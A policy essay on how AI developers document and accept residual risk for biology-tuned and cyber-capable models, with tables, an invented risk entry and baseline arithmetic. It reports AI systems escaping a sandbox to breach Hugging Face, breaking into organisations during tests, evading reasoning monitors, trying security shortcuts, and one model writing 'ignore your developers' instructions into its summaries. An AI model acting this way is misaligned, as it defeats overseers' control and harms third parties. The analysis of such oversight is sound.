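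A list of known faults, with a responsible person and a deadline for each, is practical because it lets a system go into use without anyone forgetting the faults. The missing cybersecurity refusal figures for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would have been a good entry. However, federal inspectors have often found repairs overdue.

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971. A manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable before it analyses the device, then reduces each risk, first through safer design, then through protective features such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. If a risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device.

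Reviewing safeguards before benefits keeps a large benefit from excusing a missing safeguard. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a reviewer following this order would have asked, before considering the benefits for drug discovery, whether OpenAI could practicably keep real-time blocking for the most dangerous procedures. ISO 14971 carries over less well to AI models in other ways. It covers medical devices such as heart pumps, where the patient both gets the benefit and bears the risk, and the manufacturer can count how often the pumps fail.

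### The records AI developers keep

AI developers use several kinds of document, and some of the most informative ones are private.

| Record | What it must contain | Who approves it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Largely the developer's choice, plus anything a law such as California's requires | The developer, usually without a named signatory | Anyone |
| OpenAI's internal capability and safeguard reports | Whether the model crossed a threshold, routes to harm, how well safeguards work, residual risk | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides | OpenAI staff and the board's safety committee |
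| Anthropic's risk report | How capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and an overall judgement of the risk | Anthropic's leadership | Anyone, with some passages removed |
| Safety case | A claim about safety, the argument for it and the evidence | Whoever must allow the activity | Usually the developer and its reviewers |
| EU model report | Why the risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, and when that reasoning would fail | The developer | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |

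Anthropic's risk reports appear every few months and cover the company's models together, so they are a good place to notice a risk that has built up over many small releases. A single fine-tuned model may get little space in them. Anthropic has at least described the remaining risk in words that critics can dispute, though the words are vague. In an earlier report on whether Claude might sabotage its developer's work, the company judged the risk very low but not negligible.

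The EU model report comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory must define its acceptance criteria in advance as tiers of risk, including at least one tier that its models have not reached, and leave a margin for errors in its evidence. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company sets the tiers itself, so the AI Office can check its reasoning but has no common limit to hold it to.

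Under its governance framework, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out, and won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must also revise a model's European report if connecting the model to new tools increases the risk. This requirement is useful for a biology model because customers may link it to design software and automated equipment while its weights stay the same.

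A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. For a domain-tuned biology model, the main claim might be that release to 300 approved organisations adds less than one expected death a year. That claim would rest on smaller ones, each with its own evidence, such as that novices rarely obtain accounts and that staff notice misuse within a day. A critic can then challenge a specific claim, which is hard to do with a system card that lists many test scores and ends in a general assurance.

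As part of its work inside OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine four claims, according to thezvi: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. If OpenAI removes evidence from the published reports, Apollo can explain how that weakens its conclusions.

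Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the safety case riddled with errors and blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A company writing a safety case for a model it has already decided to sell risks making the same assumption.

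In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November it was listing them among its new processes. Safety cases may need frequent revision. The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviewed, reported that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A safety case that relied on those monitors would have been weaker for the new model.

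### What OpenAI published about accepting the risk

The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card covers hazard tests and safeguards at length but has only one sentence on accepting the residual risk, in which OpenAI reports that the Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan and found that it "sufficiently mitigates the associated risks of severe harm".

The card doesn't estimate the remaining risk, even roughly in words. OpenAI reports benefits and hazards in separate sections and doesn't explain how it weighed them, which is consistent with a framework where benefit is not a formal ground for accepting risk. The card also has no expiry date or next review date, although OpenAI called the release a research preview, which would have been a natural reason to set one.

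The card also leaves out the executive who accepted the risk. It identifies the advisory group, but that group only makes recommendations.

The card also does not make clear how OpenAI got from a High rating to a sufficiently mitigated risk. It describes customer checks, refusals, monitoring and contract terms but gives no figures for any of them, such as the share of weapons requests the model refuses or the time staff take to examine a serious flag. It lists events that might lead a customer to lose access, including unresolved security concerns and a change in who uses the model. Those events would reopen the approval of only one laboratory. OpenAI says it may update the safeguards as the deployment evolves, but it names no event that would make it reconsider the release as a whole.

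OpenAI's private files are probably more detailed. Its safeguard reports are supposed to assess the residual risk, and its governance framework requires a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail. OpenAI also states in the framework that it estimates the probability and severity of biological and cyber harms. If so, it could publish a wide range with a sentence on the largest uncertainty. A published figure might suggest more precision than the evidence allows, and details about weak safeguards could help an attacker, but a wide range and one such sentence would reveal very little.

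The October record for the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), has more about the hazard. It includes a test on whether coronaviruses can enter human cells, which is closer to the pandemic dangers that the June tests left out. Infobae reported that the model scored 85.0% on the biorisk knowledge test when refusals were counted as correct, above OpenAI's guide level of 80% for High capability. With the same adjustment, it passed the High level on three of four tests. OpenAI kept the High rating and cautioned that the tests are not a complete examination of the model's ability to cause biological harm.

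Infobae's account gives the rating, the scores and the access rules, but no estimate of the remaining risk and no review date. OpenAI kept the eligibility requirements it had used for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, although the new model scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, compared with 28.9% for the old one. The requirements may well be strict enough for both models, but an acceptance record should explain why.

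The two Rosalind records also show why an entry needs the settings of every test. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on applied research tasks in the June card and 44.0% on tasks from practising scientists in the October comparison, presumably because OpenAI changed the test or how it ran it. On the day it published the addendum, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's SecureBio scores from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had used web search in that test, and the models it was compared with had not. In September, OpenAI had already used the public change log in Astra's card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Corrections like these are good record-keeping, as long as somebody checks whether the decision is still justified.

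Help Net Security's report on GPT-6 Cyber describes the rating, the access limits and the safeguards. OpenAI published one useful measure of the remaining risk: the model attacked a service outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs. That figure covers only accidents, and the report gives no comparable figure for deliberate misuse.

The wording of the general assurance hardly changes between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of three general models that the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A reader can't tell from such wording whether a specialised biology model left more or less risk than a general one.

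### An entry for an invented model

The entry below is for an invented model that a developer has tuned for vaccine laboratories. All its figures are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Tuned from a general model rated High in biology; hosted by the developer; at most 300 organisations |
| Hazard | A novice who gets an account uses the model to fix failed steps in growing a known pathogen |
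| Evidence | Against the base model: +7 points (±4) on laboratory troubleshooting, −1 (±3) on virology; no trial with people |
| Safeguards | Customer checks, hardware keys, real-time blocking for 20 procedures, 97% refusal of weapons requests, serious flags examined within a day |
| Remaining risk | 0.02 extra expected deaths a year; likely range 0.001 to 0.3; 2.5 if every estimate is too low |
| Benefit | Laboratories repeated 12% fewer experiments in a three-month trial (range 3% to 21%) |
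| Accepted by | The chief executive, by name, on 1 December 2026; an outside biosecurity adviser agreed; one committee member dissented, with reasons attached |
| Conditions | No resale through other products; head of testing to rerun cybersecurity refusal tests by 15 January 2027 |
| Review date | 1 June 2027; access ends then unless the chief executive renews the acceptance |
| Reopened by | A new base model; a link to laboratory robots; refusal of weapons requests below 95%; two stolen accounts in three months; a serious incident here or at another developer |

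The remaining risk comes from the formula in the earlier weighing of benefit and hazard. The developer assumes a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that somebody kills 10,000 people with a known pathogen. It estimates that the model would raise that chance by 10% if every would-be attacker had it, and that 2% of them get access:

0.001 × 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.02 extra expected deaths a year

The yearly chance, the uplift and the share with access could each be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. If k estimates are each uncertain by a factor f and their errors are unrelated, the result is uncertain by roughly

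f^√k

which here is 5^1.73, or about 16. This gives the likely range of 0.001 to 0.3. If all three estimates are too low by a factor of 5, the error is 125 and the risk is 2.5 deaths a year.

If the developer's limit is 1 expected death a year, the likely range is below it and the worst combination is above it, so the chief executive has to decide how seriously to take the worst combination. The errors may well be related, because if the model helps attackers more than the tests suggested, more of them will try to steal accounts. The chief executive should see both the likely range and the worst combination, and so should anyone who later asks whether the decision was reasonable.

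The estimate helps with the next decision, even though its likely range is very wide and a sceptic could fairly call it a guess. If the developer later doubles the number of customers, a reviewer can see from the entry which estimate has to change and quickly work out the new risk.

Ending access by default is the strictest part of the entry. Without it, a busy company can let an old acceptance continue because nobody reviews it. A late renewal would disrupt a laboratory in the middle of a study, so the developer should start the review well before June. Renewal can also become a formality, which is a reason to have an outsider agree to it.

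Some events should reopen an entry in the customers' favour, such as the release of an open-weight model with the same troubleshooting score.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. A week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI escaped its sandbox during testing, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that the models accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI blamed weak security controls and faster model progress than it had expected.

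The GPT-5.6 card's assurance applied to released models, but the breach came from an unreleased model under test, so a public record can be accurate and still omit a company's riskiest current activity.

OpenAI in effect withdrew its acceptance of the risk in its research systems. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate pause on research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time and let them resume only under new controls. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

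One of the new rules shifts the burden of proof to staff. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A similar rule would work for customers of a biology model, with a longer limit because an honest scientist may need time to explain an unusual request.

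OpenAI also announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and reviewing them between stages of development. OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear which decisions the group sees. OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels that month for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the changes have so far added to the old system more than replaced it.

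In September, OpenAI declined to accept the risk of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and halted its rollout after its own researchers raised concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release, and the decision depended on employees being willing to object.

The breach also led other developers to re-examine risks they had been taking. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. The invented entry therefore lists an incident at another developer among the events that reopen it, because such an incident can be evidence that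 the company's own tests have the same weakness.

OpenAI has since let any employee flag a suspected incident for review. It aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones can take longer. The EU code sets a shorter deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company must report to the AI Office within five days. Neither deadline requires anyone to reconsider a risk they have already accepted. One of the first six incidents OpenAI disclosed involved an unreleased Astra-family model that wrote instructions to ignore its developers into 27 of its own summaries. A reviewer responsible for a related fine-tuned model would want to know about this the same day, even if OpenAI was not ready to publish it.

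### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic withheld acceptance without an incident of this kind. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei argues that developers can change the size of AI's risks, so the question is how to build the technology as well as whether to build it. On that view, a developer that finds its residual risk too high should spend time lowering it before asking anyone to accept it.

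Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and to build computing systems that better protect its weights from theft. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the training delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which gives the delay a review date.

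The release is paused until the filters are good enough, with no set end date, which is safer if the filters turn out to be hard to improve. But Anthropic's staff will judge when they are good enough, and the company has a strong financial reason to decide that they are. It went public on 19 November, reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement. Anthropic could make the pause easier to trust by publishing, before the release resumes, the share of dangerous requests its filters must stop and the share of honest ones they may block.

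## How general-purpose capabilities change the review

GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights as the general model GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reported that OpenAI added no training data and no new tuning. OpenAI had made the previous version by fine-tuning GPT-5.5, so a reviewer could compare it with GPT-5.5 to see what the training had added. GPT-Rosalind-6 had no extra training to assess, yet approved customers get a model that behaves quite differently from the one everyone else uses.

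### Two refusal boundaries on one set of weights

The difference is clearest on the 60 questions of the biorisk knowledge test.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.3% (38 questions) | 78.3% (47 questions) |
| Correct if refusals count as correct | 90.0% (54 questions) | 85.0% (51 questions) |

An approved customer gets nine more correct answers out of 60 than an ordinary user of Astra. The skill in the weights is the same for both, so the gain comes from the access boundary.

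The bottom row helps check the practice of counting refusals as correct. If the two versions have the same skill, 54 and 51 both estimate the same upper limit on the general model's score. Astra's is higher, probably because it refused more often and got credit each time, including for some questions it would have answered wrongly, though chance could also explain a gap of three questions. Either way, the version that refuses less gives the tighter estimate of what the general model can do.

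OpenAI's marker for High capability on this test is 80%, or 48 questions, the score a group of experts gets when its most common answer to each question is counted. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 without the correction and 51 with it, so whether it passes depends on the scoring method. This made no practical difference, because OpenAI was already treating Astra as High in biology.

A model can have more than one refusal boundary with the same weights if it has learned to respond to a setting that the developer controls. Astra has learned to do this for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk in cybersecurity. GPT-Rosalind-6 presumably uses a similar setting to refuse less in biology.

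Making a biology model by changing a setting, with no extra training, avoids the side effects that fine-tuning can have in other fields. Most of the tests of Astra's conduct outside biology should still apply, but loosening one field could loosen another, so OpenAI should rerun the cybersecurity refusal tests with the biology setting on. OpenAI can also tighten the setting quickly if something goes wrong, whereas a boundary trained into a model may take more training to restore.

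A reviewer loses some options, though. When a developer proposes to fine-tune a biology model, the reviewer can ask the developer to leave out the virology data. GPT-Rosalind-6 has no training data of its own to leave out, so the reviewer can only ask for a narrower boundary, a shorter list of users or closer monitoring.

### The moving baseline

OpenAI compared the usefulness of GPT-Rosalind-6 with that of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the fine-tuned model it replaced. The table below shows the gains alongside those that fine-tuning had produced over GPT-5.5 in June.

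| Test | Gain from fine-tuning GPT-5.5 | Gain from moving to Astra's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | +2.4 points | +20.7 points (28.9% to 49.6%) |
| Genomics | +1.2 points | +21.0 points (16.7% to 37.7%) |
| Applied research | +4.6 points | +17.3 points (44.0% to 61.3%) |

OpenAI changed some test settings between June and October, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. In medicinal chemistry, a few months of progress in general models improved performance more than eight times as much as the biology training did.

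As general models improve, a tuned model offers less additional benefit. A chemist who could choose between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and an ordinary Astra account in October might well have been better off with Astra, except for questions that Astra refuses. The added hazard also shrinks. If a general model can already troubleshoot a failed virus culture, and an attacker can get it to answer, a tuned version that troubleshoots slightly better adds little to what the attacker could do.

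Most of the remaining difference lies in that last condition. GPT-Rosalind-6 has no more skill than Astra, so its marginal hazard comes entirely from the answers that Astra would have withheld. A reviewer therefore has to compare, field by field, which requests each version completes.

The comparison OpenAI chose also doesn't show what a laboratory that already pays for Astra would gain by applying for GPT-Rosalind-6. On medicinal chemistry questions that Astra rarely refuses, the laboratory could gain almost nothing.

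Baselines now go out of date quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 18 days after GPT-Rosalind-6. Biology capability changed little with this release. SecureBio found no distinct jump, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted slightly lower scores on the tests for High capability and small progress on those for Critical. But GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in AI self-improvement. A reviewer who had just finished with GPT-Rosalind-6 would have had to consider whether these changes mattered to the next version.

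### How Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity

Astra also reached the highest cybersecurity rating as a general model, before OpenAI made a specialised security version. On 7 August, when OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, it reported advances in programming and cybersecurity together. This is unsurprising, since finding a flaw in a program and fixing one both require understanding what the code does.

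Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws, or zero-days, in many hardened systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but partly from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

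The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but could not suggest ideas or steer it, and it could run up to 64 subagents at once. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

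Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra meets the definition therefore depends on how one reads "many hardened" systems. Two successes in OpenAI's laboratory are rather few to count as "many", and Irregular's failures show that the best defences still held. But OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating, because wrongly rating the model Critical would cause some delay and extra safeguards, while wrongly rating it High could lead to its release with too little protection.

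### Reviewing the hazard when the general model is trained

By the time GPT-Rosalind-6 reached its reviewers, its biological and cyber skills had existed inside OpenAI for at least two months. A review triggered by the biology release therefore came too late to affect how those skills arose. It was also too late to address theft, because anyone who had stolen Astra's weights in September would already have had everything in GPT-Rosalind-6 except a setting.

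The hazard review therefore has to happen during training of the general model, while the developer can still decide what data to include, how to protect the weights and whether to continue. OpenAI did some of this for Astra. It encrypted the saved versions of the model, restricted internal use, and delayed a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment, which tests the containment against roughly the skills it has to contain.

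In an early review, the developer doesn't yet know which specialised releases it will make, so it has to assume the most permissive one. For biology, this means testing a version without refusals and asking what would happen if a poorly chosen customer had it. Deciding which data to exclude also becomes harder. A developer can leave virology out of a fine-tune for medicinal chemists with little effect on their work, but leaving it out of a general model would affect every doctor, student and vaccine researcher who uses it.

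An early review can't replace the later one either. Astra's tests in September established what the weights could do, but not whether OpenAI would vet 50 laboratories or 5,000.

### Approving an access policy

If the weights have already been through a hazard review, the biology review mainly approves a policy on which users get which boundary, through which products and under what monitoring. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 in Codex, its programming agent, and in a feature called Work, but not in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab. API access requires separate approval. The model isn't available through Amazon's cloud service, where OpenAI would probably see less of what customers do. It starts switched off in Enterprise workspaces, with a two-week preview for administrators.

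In September, OpenAI announced that eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as they came out. This saves a university from applying again every few months, but it means that an organisation approved for one level of capability automatically receives the next.

In the earlier pandemic example, a model with an uplift of 20% added 0.2 expected deaths a year when 1% of would-be attackers got access. The policy mostly determines that share, and the weights mostly determine the uplift. If a new base model raises the uplift to 60%, the model adds 0.6 expected deaths a year even if the policy, customers and forms stay the same. A rule that requires a new review only when the policy changes would miss this increase, and a rule that looks only for changes to the weights would miss an equal increase caused by tripling the share of attackers who get access.

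An approval should therefore name both the weights and the policy, and lapse when either changes substantially. OpenAI would not have to vet every laboratory again for each model. It could retest the new weights, check whether the existing customer checks are still strict enough, and add checks only for customers who get the most permissive version. It would also need to retest which requests the model refuses. GPT-6.2 Astra lost some resistance to jailbreaks during development, and OpenAI had to adjust its boundaries for high-risk requests before release.

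Policies can also combine in ways that no single review covers. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually harmless steps across sessions, accounts and products. A large university might have GPT-Rosalind-6 for its biologists and Daybreak Red for its security team, each approved separately. Someone should assess what one person with access to both could do.

### Critical cyber skill in a biology model

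GPT-Rosalind-6 has all of Astra's cybersecurity skill, and OpenAI treats it as Critical in that field. OpenAI's account of the model therefore covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as biology. A biochemist who has never written an exploit may be using a model that could break into a browser if its refusals were removed.

OpenAI's checks on applicants are sensible for biology, but they hardly address whether an employee might use the model to attack a competitor's network. Protection against that depends on the cyber refusals and monitoring that come with Astra. The refusals are fairly strong. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

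The model could also cause harm without a malicious user. In Codex and Work it can run programs and change files, and a research institute's network may hold patient records and the controls for laboratory equipment. An agent with Critical skill could do serious damage if it is blocked from a dataset and looks for a way around the block. OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard hacking tasks with a shortcut through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of every Astra deployment that uses tools, and stops severe cases.

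A reviewer should press on whether the lighter monitoring of GPT-Rosalind's Research customers applies only to biology questions, which would be reasonable, or also to cybersecurity. If it covers cybersecurity, laboratories would be running a Critical model under less supervision than an ordinary account gets. A biology release should keep every safeguard that its base model needs in other fields, and the approval should list them.

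### Agents that run specialist biology tools

Biology has specialist AI models, trained on protein structures or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, April 2026) describes how biosecurity researchers used to divide the risks. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge they lacked, and specialist models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design worse pathogens. The paper argues that general agents are blurring this division because they can write and run code, which lets them operate the specialist models, modify them and help to build new ones.

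Operating specialised biological models is already routine for harmless work. A laboratory that wants a small protein to attach to a tumour cell might use one model to propose shapes, another to find sequences that fold into them and a third to check the result. Each model has its own file formats and settings, and learning to chain them used to take a specialist weeks. An agent can do the chaining and test many more designs than a person would have the patience to run. OpenAI distributes a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 biological databases and tools, including AlphaFold, and customers can use it with the standard models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

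The main risk of modifying a specialist model is that it can weaken the model's safeguards. Righetti and colleagues describe a case in which one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a general coding agent to undo part of the data exclusion in an openly published biology model. The work took a weekend, and the agent never refused. They consider the actual risk low, because better public models already existed, and the improvement on viruses that the engineer had kept out of training was not statistically significant. The case is still a reason to doubt any safeguard that relies on fine-tuning being difficult.

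Evidence is also growing on how well models can build new tools. SecureBio tested how well GPT-6.2 Astra could reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version without biological refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI test of whether a model can invent methods for problems such as predicting protein stability, graded separately for accuracy and novelty. Another exercise had Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

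The reviewer of a general model should test it with specialist tools attached, as OpenAI did in one of its biology tests for Astra. The reviewer should also check refusals on programming requests as well as biology questions, because a request to adapt a training script looks like ordinary engineering and filters for dangerous biology may miss it. The reviewer of a specialist model should assume that attackers have a capable AI agent to help them remove its safeguards.

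Data may be a bigger obstacle than programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training the 2021 version of AlphaFold would cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware, but the protein database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Where the dangerous data doesn't exist or isn't public, an agent that writes excellent training code will be of little use. Righetti and colleagues are unsure how often that will be true, so they favour restricting the most worrying new datasets.

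### The debate over general and specialised models

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recommended concentrating on models developed for biology, including language models tuned for steps towards a biological weapon, rather than on all general-purpose models. The evidence at the time supported this. A RAND trial with 45 participants and an OpenAI trial with 100 had found no statistically significant advantage from a language model over the internet alone, and developers were still struggling to make general models beat specialised ones. Some of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which make general models and so had an interest in the conclusion, but others came from universities and a research institute.

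Their view of general models has not held up. Astra reached High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity without becoming a specialised product, and GPT-Rosalind-6 is a biology model that would not be covered by any rule based on biological training. A regulator who had followed the advice strictly would have examined GPT-Rosalind-5.5 closely and given less attention to the stronger general model released three months later.

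Other parts of the paper hold up better. Peppin and colleagues wanted reviewers to study the whole chain from an idea to a released pathogen, including materials, skills and laboratories. The later trial, in which novices with AI struggled with laboratory work, supports this. They were also right that specialist models need attention. Righetti and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that developers had run biosecurity tests before fewer than 2.5% of releases of biological models, so reviewers may now be neglecting these models.

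Specialised training still has some advantages. The first GPT-Rosalind, from April, had narrow leads over the general GPT-5.4. It scored 0.751 against 0.732 on a test of biological data analysis and did better on six of eleven laboratory research tasks, with its largest gain in designing DNA and enzymes for cloning. The case for specialised training is stronger in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra even on tasks that Astra doesn't refuse. It is less clear whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is better than Astra at troubleshooting unpublished protocols. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3% in June, while Astra scored 48.4% in September, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct.

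Protein design is the most interesting test of the two positions because specialist models were supposed to have abilities there that language models lacked. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. An internal research model matched or beat specialist models on many design tasks. Researchers could add a requirement, such as where the protein should attach, by changing the prompt, whereas a specialist model may need new software or more training.

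General models have not made specialist models redundant, though. They remained clearly weak at predicting the structure of a complete protein. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, but specialist models had helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. The result is evidence for the combination of models, and it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

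OpenAI's own tests for Critical capability in biology support the same conclusion. The four tests concern experts trying to design something new, and Astra fell short of the marker on each. It scored 0.42, against a marker of 0.75, at predicting which bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying receptors from 35 mammals. It came closer at predicting which variants of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a marker of 0.600. A simple method based on a specialist protein model scored only 0.288 on that test, but OpenAI had given Astra output from that kind of model to work with. A survey of 14 outside experts informed most of the markers, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

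Reviewers should now give priority to the general model when assessing the risk of novices making known threats. To assess the risk of experts designing new threats, reviewers need to examine specialist models, the data used to train them and the general agents that operate them.

### Small steps and a fixed baseline

A moving baseline makes the marginal-risk rule unreliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineered pandemics were expected to cause 100 deaths a year before any of these models existed. Each new model is freely available and raises the risk 10% above its level with the best earlier model. The developer releases any model that adds less than 15%.

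| Release | Expected deaths a year | Increase over previous model | Increase over fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

Every release passes, and after ten of them the risk has more than doubled. If m is the increase from each model, the total after n releases is

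total = 100 × (1 + m)ⁿ

A developer can cause this climb alone if its own earlier models count towards the baseline, so a minimal fix is to exclude them. That doesn't help when several companies take turns raising the baseline.

A fixed baseline solves the problem by comparing every model with the same starting point. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 50% above the original 100. At 10% growth per release, models reach the limit after ln(1.5) / ln(1.1), or about 4.3 releases, so the fifth model fails. The developer can still offer that model only to vetted users instead of cancelling it.

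OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a roughly fixed baseline, because it measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The cybersecurity thresholds also stay fixed, since they describe what a model can do without comparing it to competing models. OpenAI's exception for less careful competitors weakens this approach, because it lets the baseline move again.

There is a good objection to fixed baselines. If four models with open weights have already raised the risk to 146 deaths a year, restricting the fifth prevents only the 15 it would add, yet honest researchers bear the full burden of the restriction. The marginal figure is the right one for deciding how much a particular safeguard is worth, but it is a poor guide to whether the overall risk is acceptable. Somebody needs to be responsible for judging that too.

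Fixed baselines also become less useful for telling models apart. GPT-5.5, Astra and both recent Rosalind models are all rated High in biology, and OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for High may be close to saturated. Trials against 2021 tools are becoming harder to run as well, because ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers and the control group would need an internet without them. A developer could partly address these problems by publishing each release's uplift over both 2021 tools and the best open-weight model of the day, with a range for each figure.
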